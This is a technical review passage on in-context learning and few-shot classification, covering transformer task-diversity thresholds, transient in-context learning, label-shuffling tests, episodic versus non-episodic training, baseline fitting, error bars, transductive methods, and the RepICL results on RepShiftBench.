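*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it learns new tasks from the prompt instead of recognising tasks it was trained on. Each task was a linear function of eight numbers, defined by a hidden weight vector *w*. The prompt contained up to 16 inputs with their noisy outputs, and the model predicted the output for the next input. Raventós and colleagues trained the model only on tasks from M randomly drawn weight vectors, then tested it on new ones.

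They chose this problem because the ideal recogniser and the ideal learner both have exact formulas:

$$\hat w_{\text{recognise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\; w_i, \qquad \hat w_{\text{learn}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors that training task *i* makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The recogniser is Genewein and colleagues' ideal Bayesian predictor applied to these M training tasks, and it has the lowest possible loss on them. The learner is ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, which is the best method for new tasks.

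A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, the new line has slope 1.5, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains the points (1, 1.5) and (2, 3). The recogniser puts nearly all its weight on slope 1, so it estimates the slope as 1.00. Ridge regression estimates it as 7.5/5.25, or 1.43. With more examples, the ridge estimate approaches 1.5, while the recogniser's stays at 1.

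With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recogniser and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, extra training made the model more like the recogniser and worse on new tasks. Above it, extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the recogniser would have had a lower training loss, so training loss is a poor guide to whether a model has learned to learn.

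The number of tasks, M, also affects when to stop training. Raventós and colleagues tracked a smaller transformer during training and found its turning point between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below that range, its predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The best stopping time grew roughly as M^0.47, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled it. Above the turning point, the model kept improving through two million steps, so early stopping was unnecessary.

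The threshold rose with the difficulty of the problem, from about 2^14 tasks for 8 dimensions to about 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate.

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar turning point at 8,192 tasks with their scrambled digits, and it also required a large enough model. They define a learning algorithm as a function whose predictions improve as the support set grows, so they measured learning by subtracting the accuracy on the first example from the accuracy on the last.

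The general solution also worked on other images. After training only on scrambled digits, the transformer saw 99 labelled pictures of clothing and classified the next one correctly 62.2% of the time, where chance is 10%. A network trained by gradient descent on the same 99 pictures reached 50.8%. The transformer scored only 19.4% on small colour photographs, so the procedure it had learned was general but not very efficient.

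A larger model can carry out a better learning procedure, but it can also memorise more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues needed a large model before the general solution appeared, while Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small model raised the number of tasks it needed.

A run that will eventually succeed can look like a failure at first. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' runs, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply, and the loss on new tasks got worse during that plateau. Larger batches shortened the plateau and more tasks lengthened it. Using one fixed label order for part of each batch removed it, and the model still learned from its examples. The fixed order seems to give the network something easy to memorise first.

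### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps, with labels still fixed and the query's class always in the context. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The model switched to recall even though the context was enough to answer every training query. Singh and colleagues suggest that recall is slightly better in the long run because attention never matches two different drawings perfectly.

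Changes to the data mostly delayed the fading of in-context learning. With a fixed total of 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 classes of 160 images. A moderate skew in class frequencies delayed the peak, and a strong skew prevented in-context learning. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider models, but at about the same rate regardless of depth.

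A penalty on the squared size of the weights was the most reliable remedy for the fading. At the right strength, it seemed to stop the fading for as long as the runs lasted, but too strong a penalty brought the fading back. The penalty also left the model with little or no ability to recall labels, which would be a drawback for a language model that has to recall facts.

Testing with flipped labels revealed a decline in in-context learning earlier than testing with new labels. In one experiment with 12,800 classes, the flipped-label score rose above 50% and then began to fall, while the score on the ordinary in-context test did not decline during the run. With 1,600 classes, the flipped-label score never reached 50%, so the model never fully overrode what it had memorised.

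*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) examines what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a query. At the end of training, the model scored almost zero on flipped labels, as expected if it had gone back to recall. Yet it also scored barely above chance when neither the query's character nor its label was in the context. The model had learned a hybrid strategy in which it recalled the query's label but could give it only if that label appeared in the prompt. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong character, the model was correct 98.7% of the time.

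The model here uses its examples only as a list of possible answers. Removing the query's class from the prompt would still reduce accuracy to chance, which could be mistaken for proof that the model reads the examples. Anyone who runs the removal test should also run the flipped-label test.

The two strategies also help each other. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. This fits the effect of Kirsch and colleagues' fixed label order. But a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy did not switch to in-context learning when the training data later allowed both, so a trainer who starts with some fixed labels should phase them out early.

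In-context learning persisted when the matching example in the prompt was the exact same drawing as the query. This is a questionable way to train for few-shot classification, because the support set and the queries should never share an image. Reshuffling the labels is safer and removes the reason in-context learning fades in this way.

Fading remains a risk when labels keep their meaning or the number of tasks is below the threshold. In those cases it makes sense to save checkpoints throughout training, test each on new tasks with flipped labels, and keep the best. None of these experiments trained a full language model, but the 2023 team saw the same fading when they replaced the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA language models.

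### Random labels in language-model prompts

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) applied the shuffled-label test to language models in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, using both ordinary and channel scoring and 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

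Random labels are a mild test, since half of them are right by chance when a task has only two possible labels. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification, but on multiple choice it kept 97% of its improvement from examples. Accuracy hardly rose beyond eight examples with either right or random labels, which is another sign of task recognition.

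Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with ordinary scoring, but by at most 2 with channel scoring, in which the model never has to produce a label. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Lampinen and colleagues note that even example problems without solutions can help, and suggest that on common tasks they may prompt the model to use a skill it already has.

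MetaICL was the least sensitive to random labels, which lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Training on episodes had not taught it to rely on the link between inputs and labels, and may have taught it to ignore that link. One likely reason is that its training kept the original label words, a shortcut that symbol tuning removes.

The finding applies to tasks that the models probably knew already, such as judging sentiment. Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning in three families of language models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. The models did fairly well by task recognition alone, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as the models grew and improved steadily with more examples. The models of 2022 are small by current standards, so a random-label test on a recent model could give a different result.

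The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition did worse at in-context learning. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters. The shared second layer in Singh and colleagues' 2025 networks suggests that the two abilities do not only compete.

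### More training tasks or longer prompts

The number of training tasks and the number of examples in a prompt do different jobs. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, separate the two in a mathematical bound. Let *n* be the number of examples in each prompt and Γ the number of training prompts, each with its own task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected squared error on a new task is at most of the order

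$$\max\left\{\; n^{-1/3}, \;\; \left(\frac{n^2}{\Gamma}\right)^{2/(q+2)} \right\}, \qquad q = d_f + \frac{3 d_x}{\alpha}$$

The number $d_f$ measures how varied the family of tasks is. A family whose members differ in only two adjustable numbers, for example, has $d_f$ = 2. The dimension of the inputs is $d_x$, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the functions are.

The first term depends only on prompt length. The second depends on how well training has covered the family of tasks, and it shrinks more slowly when tasks or inputs are more varied. Because the second term grows with *n*, longer prompts cannot make up for too few training tasks.

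The two terms are equal when Γ is about $n^{(q+14)/6}$. With $d_f$ = 2, $d_x$ = 5 and α = 1, doubling the prompt length would require about 36 times as many training tasks to keep the terms equal. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer tasks may be enough in practice. The theorem also assumes noiseless outputs and a model that fits its training prompts as well as possible, which gradient descent may not achieve.

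Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of shared structure with quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on all such functions and another on a narrow family with two degrees of freedom. The table gives the squared error on new tasks from the narrow family.

| Examples in the prompt | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the narrow family | Ridge regression on each prompt |
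|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The specialised transformer did better with eight examples than ridge regression did with 20. The transformer trained on all quadratics did worse than ridge regression when the prompt had eight or more examples. The specialised transformer's advantage comes from being trained on a single family of quadratics, so there is no reason to expect it on quadratics outside that family.

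The proof makes it harder to distinguish recognising a task from learning one. Shi and colleagues build a transformer that stores a set of representative functions and averages them, giving more weight to those that agree with the prompt. This transformer is almost the same as the recogniser from the regression experiments. It can handle a new task if some stored function is close enough, but the number of functions needed grows exponentially with $d_f$. Raventós and colleagues' transformers needed only about twice as many training tasks when the dimension doubled, so they must have learned something better than a table of known tasks.

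### What "reasoning from prompts" can mean

Lampinen and colleagues describe a more modest form of the "reasoning" that Huang and colleagues saw in PRODIGY. They compare few-shot prompting to an analogy such as "Paris is to France as London is to what?", which requires inferring a relation from one pair and applying it to another. Flipped and arbitrary labels test whether a model can do this with a relation it has not seen before.

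However, a model can use the prompt, and so pass such a check, through a very simple mechanism that few people would call reasoning. During the in-context phase of the two-layer network of 2025, one layer attached each character to the label after it, and the other found the character that matched the query and copied its label. Matching Networks are designed to do much the same.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest testing how flexibly a model learns as well as whether it learns something new. Such tests check whether the model can learn the same task from a description instead of examples, and whether it can apply what it learned in a different way. The mechanic could show a model her six photographs of valves and then ask which kind matches a written description, or how two of the kinds differ. A classifier that can only return a label from 1 to m can't be tested this way.

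## Testing transfer to a new domain against simple baselines

A model can learn from its support set and still be of little practical use. It may learn from it only when the data resemble its training data, or a logistic regression fitted to the same few examples may do just as well. A transfer test therefore needs data that differ from the training data in a stated way, and a *per-episode baseline*, which is a simple classifier fitted separately to each support set without meta-training.

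### What "new" can mean

| New at test time | Example | Still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Unseen miniImageNet classes | The kind of picture and its source |
| Data set | Bird photographs from CUB after training on ImageNet | The kind of picture, and perhaps some of the classes |
| Domain | Satellite images or skin lesions after everyday photographs | The encoder |
| Encoder | The same data set, turned into vectors by a different network | The examples and the classes |
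| Modality | Sound clips after training on text and images | Only the format, which is vectors with labels |

PRODIGY's tests on other citation graphs belong in the second row, and GEOM's tests on a left-out image domain belong in the third.

RepShiftBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to test RepICL, holds out text, images and audio in turn. Without having trained on the held-out domain, RepICL scores about 83% on images and 55% on audio. Logistic regression scores 82% and 54% on the same tasks, so RepICL's higher score on images does not mean that it transfers better to them. Accuracy on a new domain depends mostly on how hard the data are, so the difference from the baseline is more informative than the raw score.

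Whether the test data is new also has to be checked separately for the encoder. In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) trained small transformers on 64 miniImageNet classes and tested them on 20 others, but their frozen encoder had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains all the miniImageNet classes. Plain prototypes scored 98.3% on the held-out classes and the transformers 98.3% and 98.4%, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

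We can check whether a domain is new by comparing the test classes with the training classes of both the encoder and the meta-trained model, first by exact name and then by meaning. This is impossible when the encoder's training data are secret, but its accuracy without further training gives a hint. *Intervene or Trust CLIP?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well CLIP matched images to written descriptions of five classes, where chance is 20%. CLIP got 62% right on satellite images and crop diseases, 30% on skin lesions and 21% on chest X-rays. The first two domains are clearly less foreign to CLIP than the last two, though benchmarks count all four as distant.

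### Error bars that match the claim

Accuracy varies from one episode to the next, because some draws contain very similar classes or an untypical support example. Most papers report the average over $T$ episodes with a 95% margin of

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes. With σ = 10 points, 600 episodes give a margin of ±0.8 points, and halving it takes 2,400.

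Lafargue, Smith and colleagues point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024) that this margin covers only the random choice of episodes from one fixed set of images. The texture data set DTD has 840 test images. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 episodes use each image about 71 times on average. More episodes would shrink the margin further, but we would learn nothing more about other photographs of textures.

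They recomputed the margins of error using episodes that share no images. DTD has enough images for at most eight such episodes, and the margin for logistic regression on CLIP features grew from ±0.5 to ±4.5 points. With the wider margins, CLIP's 79.6% on DTD was indistinguishable from the 83.3% for features from DINO, another image encoder, although DINO was clearly better by the usual calculation. Across nine data sets, the new margins were about four times as wide on average. They were narrower only on the two largest, which have enough images for far more than 600 episodes without reusing any.

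Testing both methods on the same episodes recovers some of the lost precision. If $A$ and $B$ are their accuracies on an episode, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

An episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so the covariance between their accuracies is positive. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on photographs of traffic signs. With σ = 10 points and 600 episodes, that correlation reduces the margin of error on the difference in accuracy from ±1.1 points to ±0.6.

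The choice of statistical test can reverse which model is significantly better. On the traffic signs, the usual margins of error put a fine-tuned DINO significantly ahead of CLIP with a nearest-class-mean rule, but the paired test put CLIP significantly ahead. The way episodes were sampled probably contributed, since drawing them without reusing images also lowered average accuracies on this data set by six to nine points.

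A claim about new data sets also needs a margin of error calculated across data sets. RepShiftBench tests each text data set with 24 encoders, but the 24 results are not independent because they share the same texts and classes. Liu and colleagues therefore group the results by data set before testing for significance. If a method leads its baseline by one point on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of two points across data sets, the margin of error is about ±1 point with 19 data sets and ±3.2 with four, the number in a common cross-domain benchmark.

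Accuracy also varies between training runs. Karania and Maul trained each of their models five times, and one model's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot satellite images had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across runs. Many published methods lead their competitors by no more than that.

The number of classes and the number of examples per class in the test episodes also matter. Triantafillou and colleagues introduced Meta-Dataset in 2020, combining ten image data sets that range from handwritten characters to fungi. Its episodes vary both numbers, as real problems do. Later work often uses the same data sets but fixes both numbers, as Lafargue and colleagues did with 5-way 5-shot episodes. In their results for nine of the data sets, logistic regression on frozen CLIP or DINO features scored higher than fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons.

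### The case against episodes

Several groups found that they could match or beat meta-learning without training on episodes. They trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, removed its last layer, and used the rest as a frozen encoder. For each test episode, they then fitted a simple classifier to the support set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this by fine-tuning in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, and Tian and colleagues (2020) used logistic regression in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*.

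Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, looked for the reason. Matching Networks learn by comparing queries with support examples. They never compare two queries or two support examples with each other, although the labels of all these images are known during training. With m classes, k support examples and q queries per class, the number of compared pairs is

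$$\underbrace{m^2 k\, q}_{\text{in an episode}} \qquad\text{out of}\qquad \underbrace{\binom{m(k+q)}{2}}_{\text{in the same images}}$$

A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class contains 100 images, which form 4,950 pairs. Training uses 1,875 of these pairs (38%), made up of 375 of the 950 same-class pairs and 1,500 of the 4,000 different-class pairs.

The formula suggests another reason why Snell and colleagues got better results from episodes with more classes. Going from 5 to 20 classes gives four times as many images but 16 times as many comparisons.

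Laenen and Bertinetto replaced the episodic loss with Neighbourhood Component Analysis (NCA), a method from 2005. NCA draws an ordinary batch of images and treats each image in turn as the query, with all the others as its support set. The support images vote on the query's label as in Matching Networks, but with squared distances instead of cosines. At test time, they gave each query the label of the nearest class average, as Prototypical Networks do.

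The table gives 5-way accuracy for methods that all use a ResNet-12. MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine in each training episode. Its results and those for Tian and colleagues' method come from the original papers.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks, original episode settings | 59.8% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 81.3% |
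| Prototypical Networks, best settings found | 61.3% | 77.8% | 66.9% | 82.2% |
| MetaOptNet (episodic) | 62.6% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| NCA (no episodes) | 62.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% | 83.2% |
| Tian and colleagues (no episodes) | 62.0% | 79.6% | 69.7% | 84.4% |

NCA beat the best-tuned Prototypical Networks in every column, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and has no episode settings to tune. The episodic MetaOptNet kept up on miniImageNet but fell behind on tieredImageNet.

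Another experiment supports the explanation. When Laenen and Bertinetto trained NCA on a random fraction of the pairs in each batch, its accuracy fell to about that of episodic models that use the same fraction. Removing both the support-query split and the prototypes recovered all of the lost accuracy. The type of pair also matters, since pairs from the same class are rarer and seem to be more useful.

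This argument applies to methods whose test-time rule is fixed by hand, such as a vote or a nearest average. Training these methods only has to produce good embeddings, and any pair of labelled images can help with that. An in-context transformer also has to learn how to use a labelled support set, so it needs to train on episodes. Its training can still waste fewer labels, for instance by scoring the prediction at every position in the sequence, as Kirsch and colleagues do.

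The case against episodic training may extend somewhat beyond nearest-neighbour methods. Laenen and Bertinetto cite work that found the split between support and query inefficient for methods that solve a small convex problem on each support set, such as fitting a linear classifier. They also cite a finding that MAML keeps almost all of its accuracy when it adapts only its last layer, which suggests that its features matter more than its fast adaptation.

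### Fitting the baseline properly

A simple baseline is easy to get wrong. Woerner and colleagues compared TAIL with a linear classifier trained on each support set for 100 steps, with no penalty on large weights. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 11 image data sets with the same kind of CLIP features, but rescaled each feature to a common spread and used logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights. The baseline's average score rose from 85.6% to 88.3%, and its score on blood cells rose from 68.0% to 76.7%.

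This changes the ranking. CAML's published average on these data sets is 87.8%, which falls between the two linear classifiers. TAIL still leads all three, at about 90%. The linear baseline in PRODIGY's tests was probably weak because its classifier was also poorly fitted.

Prototypes also need care when the vectors come from a language model, because such vectors tend to point in nearly the same direction. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) turned table rows into text, embedded them, and classified new rows by a weighted vote of the labelled ones. The raw embeddings did worse than specialised tabular models. Subtracting the average embedding and adjusting the temperature of the vote for each task made the method competitive on tables with meaningful text and up to 32 labelled rows. A small model trained on other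 tables predicts the temperature, so this simple baseline also uses some meta-learning.

### One query at a time or all together

In *inductive* testing, the model can use only the support set and one query for each prediction, while in *transductive* testing it can also use all the other unlabelled queries in the episode. If a customer hands the bicycle mechanic one valve, her program has six labelled photographs and one query. If she photographs a whole box of valves, the program can also look for groups among the unlabelled pictures.

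An example shows why the extra queries help. Suppose the encoder gives each picture one number. The single support example of class A is at 0, and that of class B is at 8. The queries at 2, 3 and 4.5 belong to A, and those at 8, 9 and 10 belong to B. The boundary lies halfway between the support examples, at 4, so the query at 4.5 is wrongly assigned to B. A transductive method can add each query to its assigned class and recompute the averages. These are 1.7 for A and 7.9 for B, which moves the boundary to 4.8 and corrects the mistake.

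Rahman, Rohan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, use this procedure with one extra step. They first link each support and query image in the episode to the images most similar to it. They then use the links to compute new coordinates for every image, so that images in the same cluster end up close together. With a ResNet-10 encoder trained on miniImageNet, their method averaged 51.6% on 1-shot problems from eight other data sets, while the best of seven earlier methods averaged 48.1%. With five examples per class, it averaged 63.3%, slightly behind the best method at 63.8%.

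The seven earlier methods are inductive, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the extra information it uses, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. The method also did much worse than the best earlier method on ISIC's skin lesions, scoring 28.9% with one example per class and 35.3% with five, compared with 38.1% and 51.4%. If the first round of labels is mostly wrong, the new averages build on those errors.

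Transduction may also work less well in practice than on test episodes, where every query belongs to one of the support classes and each class usually has the same number of queries. A mechanic's box of parts might contain forty valves of one kind, two of another and a few bolts that belong to none of the classes.

### RepICL and 1,218 tasks

RepShiftBench is the broadest test so far of whether a meta-trained classifier can beat a fitted one. It pairs 59 data sets with 62 pretrained encoders for text, images and audio, which makes 1,218 tasks. It tests every method on the same 1,000 episodes of each task, all 5-way 5-shot with ten queries per class. Training covers two of the three modalities at a time and also leaves out some data sets and the most recently released encoders. This allows tests on a new data set, a new encoder, both together, and a new modality.

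On this benchmark, logistic regression beat every earlier in-context learner that Liu and colleagues tried: TAIL and two transformers for tables, TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from synthetic tables and treat each entry of an embedding as a column. TAIL's result needs some caution because its weights are not public, so Liu and colleagues retrained it from the released code. Its accuracy was close to chance on most tasks until they rescaled the embeddings to the length it was trained on. They could not run CAML because it accepts vectors of only one length.

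RepICL adds *episodic whitening* before a CAML-style transformer. From the examples in the episode, it finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA), sorts them by variation, and divides each by its spread:

$$u = \frac{W^{\top}(z-\mu)}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $z$ is an embedding, $\mu$ is the episode's average embedding, the columns of $W$ are the directions, and $v$ holds the variance along each one.

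In the earlier valve example, varying brightness caused the prototype classifier to pick class B for a query from class A. Whitening with the four support examples changes the query's squared distance to A's prototype from 9 to 0.9 and to B's from 5 to 4.9, so the classifier picks A.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but a 5-way 5-shot support set has only 25 examples, so whitening keeps 24 directions. The formula then makes all 25 support examples almost exactly equidistant from one another, whatever the encoder. The remaining information is in the positions of the queries and the order of the directions. A model has to learn how much more the first directions matter than the last, which may be why whitening helps only models trained with it.

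Liu and colleagues trained the 303-million-weight transformer on about 51 million episodes per fold, with shuffled labels. The inductive version, RepICL-I, computes the whitening from the support set alone, while the transductive version, RepICL-T, also uses the queries. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the three choices of held-out modality.

| Method | New data set | New encoder | Both new | New modality |
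|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 59.6% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 64.6% |
| TabICL | 62.2% | 72.4% | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 63.6% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| RepICL-I | 64.7% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| TAIL (transductive) | 56.4% | 69.3% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| PT-MAP (transductive) | 61.5% | 73.0% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| RepICL-T (transductive) | 66.9% | 77.6% | 70.3% | 71.5% |

RepICL-I beat logistic regression in all 12 settings, by 0.30 to 1.26 points, and the lead was statistically significant in 10 of them. On an unseen modality, the lead was 0.5 to 0.9 points. RepICL-T beat the best earlier transductive method by 2.7 to 6.7 points. PT-MAP, which estimates class centres from both the support set and the queries, was the only earlier few-shot method to beat logistic regression in any setting, and it did so only on images.

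The ablations strongly indicate that RepICL-I's gain depends on both PCA and the division by the spread. It lost 5 to 7 points without the division and 6 to 10 with a learned projection in place of PCA, and either change put it well below logistic regression. Whitening the inputs of the other methods did not help them. Logistic regression lost 0.2 to 0.3 points, TabICL up to 1.4 and TabPFN more than 6.

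The variety of the training tasks mattered less than in other work. Training on only one data set per modality lowered RepICL-I's score by up to 0.5 points, and training on one encoder per modality lowered it by up to 0.9. RepICL-T lost 1.5 to 2.4 points. Liu and colleagues chose the easiest data set and the strongest encoder for this test, which favours the restricted versions, and each version still had two modalities to learn from. Whitening gives every encoder's output the same form, which may provide some of the benefit that varied training provides in other work.

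RepICL-I does better than logistic regression on the queries that a prototype classifier gets wrong, answering 27.6% of them correctly against 24.7%. On the other queries, logistic regression is slightly better, at 92.8% against 92.3%. So RepICL-I gains by departing from the prototype classifier's answer more often, though this makes it miss a few more of the easy queries.

The transductive version helps most when the five support examples happen to be unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues identified such cases by recomputing the prototypes with the other queries' labels, which were hidden from every method. When the original prototypes were wrong and the recomputed ones right, RepICL-T was 12.6 points more accurate than RepICL-I. In the opposite case, it was 4.1 points less accurate.

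They also compared RepICL with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices inside the encoder. Across nine encoders, RepICL-T averaged 78.9%, RepICL-I 77.0%, LoRA 76.8% and logistic regression 75.9%. LoRA took about 419 milliseconds per query and RepICL about 8.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested RepICL only on 5-way 5-shot episodes, and Cao and colleagues' experiments show that a mismatch in the number of examples between training and testing can lower scores by several points. Liu and colleagues also trained each version only once. However, repeating the training from random weights instead of CAML's changed RepICL-I's scores by no more than 0.25 points, so most of its leads are probably real. Some test data sets, including ImageNet, overlap with the data used to pretrain some of the encoders. This raises the absolute scores, but logistic regression benefits too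 because it uses the same embeddings.

A lead of about one point is small in practice, and someone with a single task and a strong encoder will lose little by using logistic regression. The lead is still a counterexample, at least for episodes of this shape, to the claim that nothing learned from episodes can beat a classifier fitted to good features.

The strength of a simple baseline such as logistic regression depends on the encoder. PT-MAP beat logistic regression by 2 to 7 points on features from older convolutional networks, but on hidden states from pretrained language models it scored 44.1% and logistic regression scored 50.6%. Many few-shot methods from around 2020 were designed for convolutional networks, so their published advantages over simple baselines may not carry over to other encoders.

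### When the same method helps and hurts

Karania and Maul ran a small experiment that isolates the benefit of processing the query and the support set together. They compared three classifiers on one frozen image encoder. The first uses plain prototypes. The second passes the support examples through a two-layer transformer before averaging them. The third, WIPT, passes the query and the support examples together through the same kind of transformer, so the prototypes change with each query. They trained both transformers on miniImageNet and tested all three classifiers on CUB, EuroSAT's satellite images and ISIC.

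| Test | Prototypes | Transformer on support set | Transformer on support set and query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1-shot | 93.3% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| EuroSAT, 1-shot | 62.1% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| ISIC, 1-shot | 28.4% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| CUB, 5-shot | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| EuroSAT, 5-shot | 82.8% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| ISIC, 5-shot | 38.9% | 37.4% | 38.4% |

With five examples per class, plain prototypes had the best average on all three data sets. With one example, WIPT beat them on CUB and EuroSAT in all five training runs but lost to them on ISIC (skin lesions) in all five. Evidently, WIPT learned little from its 64 training classes of everyday objects that transfers to skin lesions, and prototypes averaged over five examples needed little correction.

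Karania and Maul also counted the answers that changed. For every 100 1-shot queries on EuroSAT, WIPT corrected 6.2 of the prototypes' errors and got 4.2 queries wrong that the prototypes had classified correctly. In the 5-shot test, it corrected 2.2 errors and introduced 2.9. Both counts are worth reporting because the net gain of two points in the 1-shot test involved about ten changed answers. The changes were concentrated among queries almost equally close to two prototypes.

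The distance measure mattered more than the transformer. WIPT trained with cosine similarity and no temperature scored 53.4% on 5-shot EuroSAT, while untrained cosine matching scored 78.7%. Processing up to five queries together did not reliably improve WIPT, unlike RepICL-T, which handles 50 queries per episode and trains on many more tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on the domain in test-time fine-tuning, which involves no episodic training. Several recent methods intervene in how CLIP weighs parts of an image while it adapts to the support set. They ran each 1-shot episode twice, once with such an intervention and once with CLIP's original predictions mixed in instead. The intervention raised accuracy by 0.72 points in episodes where the original CLIP got fewer than half of the support images right, and lowered it by 1.31 points in the others. Averaged over both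 kinds of episode, the effect would have been close to zero.

Their explanation resembles Cao and colleagues' account of the number of examples. A class representative estimated from k examples has an error of $d\sigma^2/k$, where σ² is the variance in each of the d dimensions. CLIP's own idea of the class has a fixed error δ² that does not shrink with more examples. Mixing the two, with a share γ for CLIP, gives a total error of

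$$(1-\gamma)^2\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{k} + \gamma^2\delta^2$$

which is smallest when γ is $\frac{d\sigma^2/k}{d\sigma^2/k+\delta^2}$. If dσ² is 4 and δ² is 1, CLIP should get a share of 80% with one example and 44% with five. A model that knows the domain poorly has a large δ² and deserves a smaller share.

Their method, CoGA, uses CLIP's accuracy on the support set to choose between the two procedures before adapting. It averaged 59.6% on the 1-shot tests of four distant domains, 2.8 points above the best competitor, but none of the 20 methods in their comparison exceeded 24.2% on the chest X-rays. A method can't gain much from five examples if the encoder does not separate the classes.

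### A checklist for transfer claims

A claim that a meta-trained model transfers to a new domain deserves acceptance if its evidence meets these conditions:

1. The paper states what was new to the meta-trained model and, separately, what was new to the encoder. It reports overlapping classes, or says that nobody can check them.
2. The baselines include logistic regression on the same frozen features, with rescaled inputs and a penalty on large weights, as well as plain prototypes.
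3. All methods use the same fixed list of episodes, and the margin applies to the paired difference.
4. The margin also reflects variation between data sets, and the differences are larger than those between training runs.
5. Transductive methods compete with other transductive methods, and at least one test has unequal numbers of queries per class.
6. The results appear separately for each data set, next to chance accuracy, so that a gain in one domain cannot hide a loss in another.
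7. Some test episodes have a different number of classes or examples than the training episodes.
8. Accuracy in the new domain rises with more support examples and follows flipped labels, which shows that the model learns there and does not rely on what its encoder already knows.

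## Extending the method to learning from trial and error

A support set contains the right answers, but an agent that has to use a website or win a game often has only its own earlier attempts and their outcomes. Several recent projects train language models to learn from that record. The model attempts the same task several times with fixed weights, each attempt and its outcome stay in the prompt, and training rewards success on later attempts as well as the first.

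Suppose the bicycle mechanic uses a program to order parts from a new supplier's website. The site rejects the first order because it lacks a thread size, and the second because the supplier sells only boxes of ten. The third order goes through. Nobody showed the program a correct order, but the two rejections gave it the information it needed.

In reinforcement-learning papers, an "episode" is one attempt, so "cross-episode" training means training across attempts. An m-way k-shot episode corresponds most closely to the whole series of attempts, with the earlier ones as the support set and the next one as the query.

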